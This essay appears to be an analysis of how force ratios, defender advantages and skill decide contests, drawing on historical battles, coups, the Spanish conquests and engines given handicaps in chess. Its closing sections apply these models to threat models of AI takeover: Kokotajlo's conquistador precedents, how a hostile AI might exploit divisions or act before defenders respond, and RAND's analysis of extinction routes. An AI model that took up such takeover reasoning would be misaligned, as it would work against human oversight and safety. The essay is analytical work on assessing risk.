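| Seventeenth century | Number of men | 0.70 | 0.47 to 0.94 | 23 (10 to 110) |
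| Second World War | "Combat power" | 3.42 | 2.1 to 4.7 | 1.9 (1.6 to 2.9) |

The ranges come from Hwang's standard errors, and R is calculated assuming no bias towards either side. By these estimates, an army with twice its opponent's strength won 62% of the time in the seventeenth century and 91% of the time in the Second World War. The older records don't identify the attacker, so d can't be estimated from them.

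Combat power is a score that adjusts the number of troops for their quality, weapons and circumstances. Estimates of r depend heavily on how many of these adjustments the measure of strength includes, so the estimates don't show that war became five times as decisive. Suppose the true r is 3, but one side's troops are twice as good as the other's and the analyst doesn't know which side's. An army with twice the men then has either four times the effective effort or the same effective effort, so it wins either 98% or 50% of the time, which averages 74%. An analyst who counted only the number of troops would estimate r at about 1.5.

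Both figures can therefore be right for different purposes. The value of r is high for someone who can judge the quality of both armies and low for someone who can only count soldiers.

The high figure may also partly reflect circular reasoning. The Dupuy Institute, which maintains large databases of historical battles, quotes a maxim of the military historian Trevor Dupuy that whenever an outnumbered force succeeded, its combat power was greater than the loser's. If historians rate an army's quality more generously because it won, combat power will seem to have decided battles that were actually decided by luck.

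*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) raises the same worry about hindsight, since the historians who scored morale and leadership knew the outcomes. It also reports a reply by political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam. They argue that serious bias would make the scores correlate extremely strongly with victory, but that few of the relationships are even statistically significant.

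That reply is hard to reconcile with a larger analysis of the same kind of data. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and concluded that superior numbers remained crucial throughout, despite progress in weapons. In their results, as Jia and Skaperdas tabulate them, raising the force ratio by 1 adds about 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. Better leadership adds 45 points, better morale 27 and surprise 14. Leadership may matter that much, but it is also the quality historians would be most likely to attribute to a side because they know it won.

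If attackers won between 40% and 70% of these battles, the 5 points imply an r of roughly 0.5. In the ratio form, the attacker's chance of winning, p, rises with the force ratio at a rate of r p(1 − p) divided by the ratio, which averaged 2.16 in these battles. The estimate measures the effect of numbers with leadership, morale and the other factors held constant, and a few very lopsided battles could have lowered it. Still, it is closer to Hwang's figure for the seventeenth century than to the one for the Second World War.

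Rotte and Schmidt also included a variable for posture, roughly how well the defender had prepared its position. It had no detectable effect, which is surprising because armies put so much effort into digging trenches. This may be because commanders attack prepared positions only when they have some other advantage that isn't recorded in the data.

### Does the ratio matter, or the gap?

Hwang's seventeenth-century data favour the ratio form over the difference form. With the same number of parameters, the fitted ratio form makes the observed results about 300,000 times as probable as the fitted difference form does. But the ratio form correctly predicts the winner in only seven more battles than the difference form, 213 against 206.

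Hwang also fitted a more general formula with an extra parameter that is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, so the data are compatible with the ratio form but not with the difference form. Hwang couldn't repeat the comparison for the Second World War, because the records for that war give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, not each side's total.

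In *How does size matter for military success*, Mildenberger and Pietri (2018) compared four formulas on a much larger sample, 19,229 battles fought in a computer game in January 2011. An earlier abstract for the project, Massoni, Mildenberger and Pietri's *Comparing Contest Success Functions*, identifies the game as EVE Online, in which beaten players lose their spaceships. The game's developer supplied complete records, so the researchers did not have to estimate the forces from chronicles.

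The best fit was a relative-difference form, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between the forces relative to their size. If "size" means the total of both forces, the simplest version is:

p = 1/2 + s × (x − y) / (x + y)

With a slope s of one half, this is the same as the ratio form with r = 1. With a steeper slope, the attacker's chance of winning reaches 100% at a finite advantage, unlike in the ratio form. At s = 1, for example, the attacker is certain to win once it has three times the defender's force, whereas in the ratio form with r = 1 it would still lose a quarter of the time.

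In both the relative-difference form and the ratio form, doubling both forces leaves the chance of winning unchanged. A fixed gap therefore matters less as forces grow, both in the seventeenth-century battles and in the game. Ewerhart (2021) notes in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that economists had already proposed alternatives to the difference form, partly because it handles changes in scale badly.

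### Does an attacker need three to one?

Military planners often say that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. In the US Army's more specific version, the defender has a better than even chance against an attacker about three times as strong. The attacker would then need an R of at least 3 for a 50% chance. That requires a defender multiplier d of at least 2.2 at r = 0.7, 3 at r = 1 and 9 at r = 2.

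The three-to-one rule grew out of the American Civil War, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019). People have since applied it to losses as well as victories, and the institute found three contradictory versions of this. Depending on the version, an attacker who outnumbers the defender three to one is supposed to lose three times as many men as the defender, the same number, or a third as many.

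Christopher Lawrence, director of the Dupuy Institute, is the rule's most persistent critic. He writes that in more than thirty years in the field he has seen no historical evidence for the Army's version. In 2019 the institute compared the rule with 672 division-level engagements fought between 1904 and 1991, and reported a very clear link between force ratios and results. But outnumbered attackers win far too often for the rule to be right as stated. By the institute's count, in the Second World War they won 2 of 9 engagements (22%) at attacker-to-defender ratios from 0.25 to 0.49, and 15 of 50 (30%) at ratios from 0.50 to 0.98.

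These two figures show how easily a small sample can produce a required force ratio of three. With 0.35 and 0.70 as typical force ratios for the two groups, fitting the ratio form with a defender multiplier gives r = 0.58 and d = 1.9. The attacker then needs 3.0 times the defender's strength for an even chance, which matches the rule. But the 22% is two wins in nine battles. If the attackers had won only one of those battles, the same calculation would put the required ratio at 1.1. If they had won three, the more heavily outnumbered attackers would have done better than the others, and the calculation would give a meaningless result.

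### What happens when each side attacks the other?

Attackers may succeed often because defending offers little advantage or because they are the better army. These explanations are easier to separate when the same armies attack each other in turn. The Dupuy Institute's *More Combat Results Tables from War by Numbers* gives each side's success rate when attacking in the fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943.

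| German force ratio | German attacks that failed | Soviet force ratio | Soviet attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 to 1.06 | 20% of 5 | 0.40 to 1.05 | 70% of 10 |
| 1.18 to 1.87 | 6% of 17 | 1.20 to 1.65 | 50% of 11 |
| 1.91 and higher | 0% of 21 | 1.91 to 2.89 | 44% of 9 |

The top row compares attacks near numerical parity. Let g be the effectiveness of a German soldier relative to a Soviet one, and treat the numbers as equal. German attackers won four times out of five, so g^r / d = 4. Soviet attackers won three times out of ten, so 1 / (d g^r) = 3/7. Dividing the first equation by the second removes d:

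g^(2r) = 28/3, so g = 3.06^(1/r)

If r = 1, a German soldier was worth about three Soviet soldiers. If r = 2, he was worth 1.75, and Hwang's two estimates of r give 4.9 and 1.4. The same battle results are therefore consistent with a large or a modest gap in effectiveness, depending on how much luck affected them.

Multiplying the equations removes g instead and gives d = 0.76, which would mean that attacking was an advantage. But if the Germans had lost two of their five attacks instead of one, d would be 1.25, favouring the defender, and g at r = 1 would fall from 3.1 to 1.9. Even if both armies had been equally good at attacking, a German lead at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

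Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the rest of the table shows that the Germans lost only 2 of 43 attacks and the Soviets more than half of 30. The table is a much weaker guide to the size of the gap, because all the engagements come from a few months of fighting between the same armies, and a headcount leaves out tanks, guns and aircraft. The Soviet figures still fit poorly with the three-to-one rule, since Soviet attackers had about an even chance against an apparently better army with only 1.2 to 1.65 times the defenders' numbers.

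The Dupuy Institute reports a larger sample from Italy, where American attackers won 42% of 26 engagements at force ratios of 1.22 to 1.49. If we take 1.35 as a typical ratio, the Germans' position and quality together were worth a multiplier of 1.8 at r = 1, or 2.5 at r = 2.

Losses can also be used to separate the advantage of defending from the Germans' greater effectiveness. In The Dupuy Institute's figures, American attackers lost an average of 2.41 men for each German lost, while German attackers lost 1.14 for each Allied soldier lost. The two-way calculation then implies that attackers lost about 1.7 times as many men as equally effective defenders, and that the Germans were about 1.5 times as good at inflicting losses as their opponents. These estimates are approximate, because the Americans attacked with a larger numerical advantage and more than half of the German attacks were against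 British forces. A ratio of losses also doesn't measure the chance of winning. But 1.7 seems a more plausible figure than 3 for the ordinary advantage of defending.

### Commanders choose their battles

A commander who expects to lose will usually wait, look for another place to attack or ask for reinforcements, so attacks with a good chance of success are overrepresented in the records.

Suppose two forces are equal in size and the defender is ready half the time. An attack has a 20% chance of success when the defender is ready and a 70% chance when it is not, so an attack at a random moment has a 45% chance. Now suppose the attacker has scouts who are right about the defender's readiness 80% of the time, and it attacks only when they report that the defender is unready. It then wins 60% of its attacks. A historian who knew only the force sizes and the outcomes would estimate d at 0.67 and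 conclude that the attacker had the advantage, even though d would be 1.2 for an attack at a random moment.

Between 1600 and 1900, attackers outnumbered by more than two to one won 54% of 13 battles in the Dupuy Institute's database. This probably reflects when generals chose to attack, rather than an advantage of small armies. A general who attacks an army more than twice the size of his own presumably has a good reason, such as much better troops or an enemy in disorder.

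Selection can also hide how much numbers help an attacker. When American forces attacked the Japanese in 1945, they won all 20 engagements with fewer than 2.9 attackers per defender, but lost 3 of 14 at ratios between about 3 and 4, and 1 of 26 at higher ratios. This is probably because the Americans brought more men where they expected more resistance. Where commanders do this, estimates of both r and d from the raw data will be too low.

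Defenders' choices can bias the record in the opposite direction. A weak army that expects an attack may retreat, leaving no battle to record. The missing battles would have been easy victories for the attacker, so leaving them out makes defending look safer than it is. Raw success rates probably still understate the defender's advantage overall, because the attacker usually makes the final decision on whether to fight, but nobody has measured how the two effects compare in size.

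Measuring how much protection a wall or a trench provides requires the success rate of attacks made at random moments. The raw success rate is better for predicting how often real attacks will succeed, because future attackers will also choose when to attack. A patient attacker with good intelligence would succeed more often than either rate.

Jia and Skaperdas point out that both sides decide how many troops to commit with the expected result in mind, and may change the number during the battle. A side that is clearly winning can hold back its reserves, while one that has lost half its men often gives up. The final troop numbers are therefore partly a result of how the battle went, as well as a cause of its outcome. They expect this to matter less in large battles than in small ones, and recommend dropping the affected cases or using instrumental variables, which are factors that changed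 the size of an army but had no other influence on the outcome. Good instruments for battles are hard to find. Technology has also changed so much that Rotte and Schmidt divide the years since 1600 into seven periods, which leaves fewer battles for each estimate.

Choosing the formula poses a similar problem. Jia and Skaperdas cite a survey of other fields which concluded that telling the main success functions apart statistically would take an unrealistic amount of data. They suggest Bayesian comparisons of how probable the data are under each formula, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters.

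### Why do half of all coups succeed?

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counts 457 coup attempts, of which 227, or just under 50%, succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to remove the chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

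Plotters have succeeded far more often than the all-fronts model would predict. Suppose they command 5% of the army and must take ten sites, with both sides spreading their forces evenly. At r = 1, they have a 5% chance at each site and about one chance in ten trillion of taking all ten. Even with half the army, they would succeed only once in a thousand attempts.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers a different explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014), based partly on interviews with participants in coups in Ghana. He argues that most officers want above all to avoid a civil war within the army and to avoid ending up on the losing side, so they try to work out what the other officers will do. The plotters win if they can persuade everyone that they have already won, which is why they so often try to seize the radio station.

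A small example shows how this changes the contest. Suppose joining a coup is worth +1 to an officer if it succeeds and −3 if it fails, while staying loyal is worth −1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With q as the officer's estimate of the coup's chance, joining is better if:

q − 3(1 − q) > −q

That is true when q is above 60%. If all the officers think the coup has a 65% chance of success, they all join and it succeeds, but if they all put the chance at 55%, they stay in barracks and it fails. The plotters need to raise this shared expectation by a few percentage points to win all the fronts at once, and don't have to defeat the army unit by unit.

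The same mechanism can save a government that has lost several fronts. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior. They formally controlled nearly every armed organisation in the Soviet Union, but key units would not act against the crowds in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Spain in 1981, rebel officers held almost the whole parliament hostage. Their coup failed after the king telephoned commanders around the country and opposed it on television.

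An incumbent still has an advantage in this model, because an officer who does nothing in effect supports the government. Doubt therefore favours the defender, much as a head start does. The advantage disappears quickly once officers expect the government to fall.

The 50% figure needs the same caution as the battle data, because plotters move when they think they can win. An overt attempt is also usually the end of a longer process. If the authorities secretly uncovered two plots for every overt attempt, only a sixth of all plots would succeed. About two thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas, many of them in states where the army had seized power before. The plotters were also, by definition, insiders who already held ranks, knew the other officers and could give orders that soldiers were used to obeying. Singh finds that attempts led by the most senior officers succeed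 much more often than those led by junior officers or enlisted men. The record therefore provides very little evidence about how an outsider would fare.

### How often does the weaker side win a war?

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) examined nearly 200 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. The weaker side won almost 30% of them, and its share of wins rose over time, with the largest increase after 1950.

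The 30% is mainly evidence of how well defenders hold out against much stronger attackers, though people sometimes cite results like this as proof that a small challenger can bring down a large state. Arreguín-Toft assumes for the analysis that the strong side was the attacker, which was true of most of these wars. A victory for the weak side therefore usually meant that it had survived an invasion or driven out an occupier. He cites a count by the political scientist T. V. Paul of twenty wars that the weaker side started between 394 BC and 1993, but only eleven of those are in Arreguín-Toft's data.

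The five-to-one threshold is also less extreme than it sounds. Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's score because large powers have commitments elsewhere. A country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers therefore scores about ten times as high before the halving and just over five times as high after it.

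If every war had been at that threshold, a 70% success rate for the stronger side would imply a d of only 1.4 at r = 1. If the stronger side typically had ten times as many soldiers as its opponent, d would be 4.3. At r = 2, d would be 4.3 in the first case and 43 in the second. Without an independent estimate of r, the success rate barely constrains d.

The debate about why strong countries lose is more informative, because the explanations correspond to different parts of the contest models. Andrew Mack argued in a 1975 article that the weak side usually has an advantage in stakes. It is fighting for survival, while the strong side's public or elites tire of a distant war and force a withdrawal.

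Arreguín-Toft objects that powerful states often behave as if their survival were at stake when it isn't, as Britain did in the South African War and the United States did in Vietnam. He adds that Mack's theory can't explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why the weak have become more successful over time at the same gap in power.

His own explanation is a mismatch of strategies. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one aims to break its will through guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. He expects the stronger side to win quickly when both sides choose the same approach. When they choose opposite approaches, the strong side's attacks miss their targets, the war drags on and the weak side tends to win. He attributes the trend since 1950 to armies that trained for tank warfare in Europe and then met opponents who had learned from Mao's campaigns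 in China.

This is close to the model of Dunne and colleagues, in which challengers choose methods that the incumbent has not prepared for. If Arreguín-Toft is right, more soldiers of the same kind will help the strong side much less than the ratio form suggests, but changing methods could help a great deal. However, a strategy is easier to call mismatched after it has failed, which is a reason for caution. Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide and a population willing to help, and they leave farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands, which may be unbearable if the enemy shows no restraint.

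### Did a few hundred Spaniards topple two empires?

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. Taken at face value, these are the most extreme cases on record of a small attacker overcoming a large, established state.

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) explains the Spanish conquest mainly by horses, steel weapons, writing and Old World diseases. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues that accounts of a handful of adventurers leave out most of the people who fought. Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, joined Cortés, and other cities followed. By the final siege he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. If there were 75,000 allies, the Spaniards made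 up little more than 1% of the army, and counting only them would overestimate the army's effectiveness per soldier by a factor of more than 80.

Cortés's earlier setback fits Restall's account. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them, despite their steel weapons and horses. The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala, and smallpox then struck the capital before the siege began. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, and found allies among peoples who resented Inca rule.

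In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests as precedents for a takeover by advanced AI. He accepts that the allies were essential, but doesn't think they make the cases less worrying, because the Spaniards, not their allies, ended up in charge. In his view, the important skill was finding and exploiting divisions in a foreign political system, which the Spaniards did with only a modest lead in technology and a poor knowledge of the societies they had entered.

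Restall and Kokotajlo can both be right about the facts, because Restall's point is about how much effective effort the attack required and Kokotajlo's is about who has to supply it. For the models, the conquests are mainly useful as evidence that an attacker with very few resources can sometimes acquire the rest from the defender's own subjects and rivals. They are poor evidence that 500 men can overpower an empire, since the attacking side had an army of a more ordinary size by the time it won. The capture of Atahualpa also resembles a coup more than a battle, because the Inca state was so centralised that seizing one man paralysed much of it for months, although serious resistance came later and lasted for decades.

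The famous conquests are a sample selected for success. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men and equipment similar to that of the successful expeditions, hoping to repeat the conquest of Mexico. Four of those who marched inland survived to reach Spanish territory. Counting such failures would considerably lower the success rate of small expeditions, but it is unclear by how much, because historians disagree about which expeditions were attempts at conquest.

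## How much skill does it take to overcome a handicap in chess?

When one chess player is far better than the other, the better one often starts with a piece missing. Chess players call this "giving odds", but "handicap" avoids confusion with the odds of winning. Chess provides much cleaner data than war because ratings measure both players' skill, a missing rook is the same handicap in every game, and players can repeat the experiment thousands of times.

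### Elo ratings as a contest success function

FIDE, the international chess federation, uses the Elo system to rate players. The system turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If g is the attacker's rating minus the defender's, and p is the attacker's expected score, then:

p / (1 − p) = 10^(g/400)

The Elo formula is the difference form, with ratings as efforts and k = 0.0058. It is also the ratio form with r = 1, if we define a player's effort as 10^(rating/400).

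A handicap worth h points has the same effect as adding h points to the defender's rating. It divides the attacker's odds by 10^(h/400), so it works like the multiplier d:

d = 10^(h/400)

Suppose an engine rated 3000 plays a master rated 2200 and gives a handicap worth 600 rating points. Without the handicap, the engine's 800-point lead would give it odds of 100 to 1 and an expected score of 99%. The handicap divides those odds by 31.6 (the value of d), which lowers them to 3.2 to 1 and the expected score to 76%. With this handicap, the engine would need a rating lead of 600 points to score 50%, 982 to score 90% and 1,398 to score 99%.

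The same rating lead represents a different advantage in effort depending on r. A 400-point lead is a tenfold advantage at r = 1 but only about a threefold one at r = 2. The value of d is the same in both cases.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes a series of games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. titotal estimates a FIDE rating of about 1100 for the human and 3549 for the engine. With a gap of 2,449 points, the Elo formula gives the human one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. Stockfish had about a second per move, and titotal mentions no time limit for the human.

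| Missing from Stockfish | Human result | Implied value of the handicap | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | About 1 win in 50 games | 1,800 points | 27,000 |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 games | 2,450 points | 1.3 million |
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games | 2,800 points | 12 million |

titotal also tried a few games with only a knight missing and lost them all.

The method against Stockfish was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Even exchanges increase the relative lead. By the usual count of piece values, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the bishops and knights have been exchanged, the count is 27 against 18, a lead of 50%. The extra rook was less useful because it starts in the corner and usually comes into play late. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the material.

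The implied values are far too large to take literally. The formula is crude over such a wide gap, and two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The implied values also conflict with the experience of Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played many handicap games. In a passage titotal quotes, Kaufman says that the value of a knight depends heavily on the weaker player's skill.

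| Weaker player | Value of an extra knight | d |
|---|---|---|
| International Master, about 2400 | 1,000 points | 316 |
| 1800 | 600 points | 32 |
| 1400 | 400 points | 10 |
| 1100 | 300 points | 5.6 |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 points | 1.3 |

Stockfish probably plays far below its normal rating without a queen, since a queen can hardly be worth 2,800 points to a player rated 1100 if a knight is worth 300. An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply, so when every move loses against best replies, it does little to favour moves that a human would find difficult.

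### Engines trained to play without a piece

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned chess mainly by playing against itself. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, puts it roughly level with Stockfish, with a rating of over 3600. Leela's developers have made versions for handicap games.

Leela Chess Zero's developers started with an ordinary network and a setting called Contempt, which tells the engine to expect a weaker opponent. Results got worse as more pieces were removed. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the network sometimes played as if its missing bishops were still on the board. Even so, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that without a queen it performed at about 1800 in rapid games on Lichess, a free chess website with its own ratings. titotal, whose rapid rating there was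 1600, won nine in ten games against Stockfish without a queen, which implies that Stockfish performed at only about 1200.

The next step was to train networks specifically for handicap games. Leela played the training games without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Each network started from one that already played ordinary chess well and needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

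Two matches against grandmasters with nearly identical ratings come close to a controlled comparison. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results, both for matches in which Leela had no knight:

| Opponent | Leela's network | Human score, all games | Human score at 3+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Ordinary, with Contempt | 7 out of 10 | 4.5 out of 6 |
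| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Trained for the handicap | 4.5 out of 14 | 2 out of 10 |

Over all the games, the human's odds fell by a factor of five, equivalent to about 280 rating points. At 3+2 (three minutes per player plus two seconds per move), they fell by a factor of twelve. The samples are small and the two players may differ in how well they handle such games, but the material on the board was the same.

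The search also needed changing. A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and more searching normally makes it stronger. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, shows that Leela did worse with more searching when it played without a queen. Against a fixed opponent, it won 35% of the time when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. The deeper search found the refutations of its own traps, including many that a weaker opponent would have missed.

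Joshi's method searches Leela's own moves in the usual way. For each of the opponent's turns, it stops updating its forecast of the reply after a small number of visits, then draws replies at random from that forecast. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making mistakes even as Leela searches further ahead. With this method, Leela won 58% of the time at 800 positions per move and 82% at 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against humans online.

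Underestimating the opponent too much also leads to blunders. In the discussion that Kaufman started, another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, says that a newer version spends part of each search on the ordinary method to prevent them.

In March 2025, soon after this upgrade, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz rating a human would need to break even in serious games at 5+3:

| Missing from Leela | Rating needed, Leela playing White | Rating needed, Leela playing Black |
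|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2550 | 2400 |
| Rook | 3050 | 3000 |
| Knight | 3200 | no estimate |

Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, was rated 3131 in that pool, so Kaufman expected even him to lose a match against Leela if Leela played without a knight. Kaufman says that ten years earlier, ordinary grandmasters were about even with the best engine at that handicap in 3+2 games.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, tested several of the handicaps against Leela in 2025. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match of bullet games, which are faster than blitz, when Leela had no queen. He lost a blitz match 14–2 when it had no knight, and another, at 3+2, by 9.5–4.5 when it had no rook. The two blitz scores suggest that a rook was worth about 200 rating points more than a knight, compared with 150 in Kaufman's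 estimates. However, Nakamura had White in eight of the rook games, and having White is worth roughly 100 points in handicap chess by Leela Chess Zero's estimate.

### What does extra time do for the defender?

All of these blitz results depend on the defender having only a few seconds per move. In the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that such fast games prove nothing because simple oversights are too common. Kaufman replied that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower in long games.

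Two knight-handicap matches support this. Marcogio9 reports that the specialised network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at 15+10, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster of similar strength with a FIDE rating of 2473, played eight games at 60+30 and won 4.5–3.5. VnExpress says he won the first two games by keeping the pawns in a blocked, symmetrical formation, which engines have traditionally handled badly. Later, when leading the match, he accepted draws in positions where he was ahead.

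The largest test in long games took place at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook and the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. The humans competed for prize money, and playing in one place made cheating difficult. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer.

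| Games without a rook | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90+30, Jerusalem | 2166 FIDE | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |
| Mostly 3+2, grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |

The difference is about 600 points, so giving the human more time cut Leela's odds by a factor of roughly 30. Leela's performance also depends on its opponents, which may explain part of the difference. Against the stronger players in Jerusalem it reached 2417, which reduces the difference to about 500 points. Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the human has played the opening well. Weaker players accept such draws, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

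The defence was still hard with extra time. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with an engine's choices. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

Based on this event, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at a 90+30 time control, a human needs a FIDE rating of about 2400 to break even against Leela when it starts without a rook, and about 2600 when it starts without a knight. If Leela's normal strength is 3600, the rook is worth 1,200 points and the knight 1,000, so d is about 1,000 for the rook and 316 for the knight. These values are rough because engines earn such ratings mostly against other engines.

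In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against Leela, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without the queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of which gave each player three minutes with no added time per move. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and Jeffery Xiong, with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, eventually won 20–14.

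At 3+1, Leela's performance rating was 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's and 3036 on Chess.com's, so a break-even rating means little without knowing which pool it comes from. Leela performed over 100 points better at the faster time controls, but some of that difference reflects practice, since most players tried the faster games first and were learning Leela's methods as they played. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day.

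A second challenge opened on 21 March, at 3+0, with both of Leela's knights missing. Kaufman considered this a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight, but Leela's results had been almost as good. He attributed this to training, because Leela now had a network trained for two missing knights, while in the first challenge it had used one trained for a missing rook.

### Why can't enough skill overcome any handicap?

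A large enough rating lead cannot make up for every handicap in chess, although the Elo formula implies that it can. Chess is a finite game without hidden information, so every position has a fixed result under perfect play. A player who starts without a queen is almost certainly in a lost position, and would lose every game, however skilled, against a defender who always finds the right reply.

Skill helps the attacker here only if the defender makes mistakes. In the same discussion as Whittington, Graham Laight points out that an engine giving a queen for a knight cannot win, or even draw, unless the human blunders.

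A simple model shows how this limits the attacker. Let e be the chance that the defender makes a mistake on any one move that is large enough to throw away the win. Each move is like a front in a single-breach attack, so the chance of at least one such mistake in n moves is 1 − (1 − e)^n.

Players who beat Leela in the queen-for-knight challenge needed more than 70 moves on average. Over 70 moves, the attacker gets at least one chance 51% of the time if the defender has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each move, 7% of the time if that chance is 0.1%, and never if it is zero. A more skilful attacker can make mistakes more likely by creating complicated positions, and can prolong the game by avoiding exchanges. The defender can make mistakes less likely by taking more time, and can shorten the game by simplifying the position. Real mistakes vary in size, and a player with an extra queen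 can often lose a piece and still be winning.

In Kaufman's figures for a knight handicap, d rises from 1.3 for a child to 316 for an International Master, because better players waste less of their advantage. As the defender approaches perfection, the d required grows without limit. A value of d measured against one kind of defender may therefore be badly wrong for another, even if both have the same structural advantage.

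A defender who needs only a draw is even safer. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 71% but won only 58% of its games, so if an incumbent kept its position after every draw, the handicap would be worth about 100 points more. Pablo Restrepo, who is rated 2082 on Lichess, gives a more extreme example in the discussion of Nakamura's matches. He played 14 games at 3+2 against Leela, which played without a rook, and drew five by blocking the position and moving his king back and forth. Kaufman estimates that a player would need a rating of 3000 for an even match, so Restrepo should have scored less than 1%, but he scored 18%.

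### How much of this carries over to other conflicts?

There are good reasons to think that chess understates the value of skill. titotal notes that real conflicts can involve secret information, a much wider choice of strategies, new technology and the chance to win over people on the other side. A real attacker can also choose where to fight, hide its preparations until the defender's advantage is small, and sometimes act several times before the defender responds, whereas a chess player has to start from the given position and wait for a reply after each move. A commenter on the forum version of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* adds that a losing player who overturns the board forfeits unless they can also coerce the judges, which may be a good strategy outside chess.

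Chess also makes things easier for a skilful attacker in some ways. The human has to defend alone, and the organisers took care to exclude anyone using a computer. With help from an ordinary engine, even a beginner would almost certainly beat Leela when it plays without a queen. Real defenders can ask for advice, bring in allies and use machines of their own. Many also have much more time to decide than a blitz player, although this doesn't help against an attack that is over in minutes.

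Leela also practised in hundreds of thousands of training games, which it could lose without consequence. Because the rules were fixed, these games differed from the real contest only in the opponent. Someone planning to overthrow a government cannot rehearse nearly as accurately, and may not survive the first failure. Better models of how institutions respond would narrow this difference.

The size of the handicap is also a problem. Even without a queen, Leela starts with 77% of its opponent's material. titotal thinks a 30% lead like the opponent's would be far too small to decide a real conflict between humans and a much more intelligent AI, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. But the resource gap could also be far larger than any in these matches, particularly if people discovered a hostile system early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.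 The matches provide no estimate of d for an attacker with a hundredth of the defender's resources, which in chess would have only a king and could not win.

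## How large an advantage would an AI need against human institutions and infrastructure?

The advantage an AI would need over its opponents in how well it uses resources depends heavily on how many separate contests it must win, and writers on the subject disagree about that number.

### One front or many?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the American research institute RAND, examines three ways an AI might kill everyone: nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering. In the passages that The Sociable quotes, RAND's researchers found no plausible way for an AI to overcome the existing constraints on nuclear weapons and cause extinction. With pathogens, an AI would have to acquire, design, process, weaponise and deploy them, and would have more to do after the pandemic began. The report also lists four things an AI would need whichever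 method it used: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to get people's help without being found out, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

To kill every human, an attacker would have to succeed on all fronts, which is demanding. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND researcher Vermeer calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

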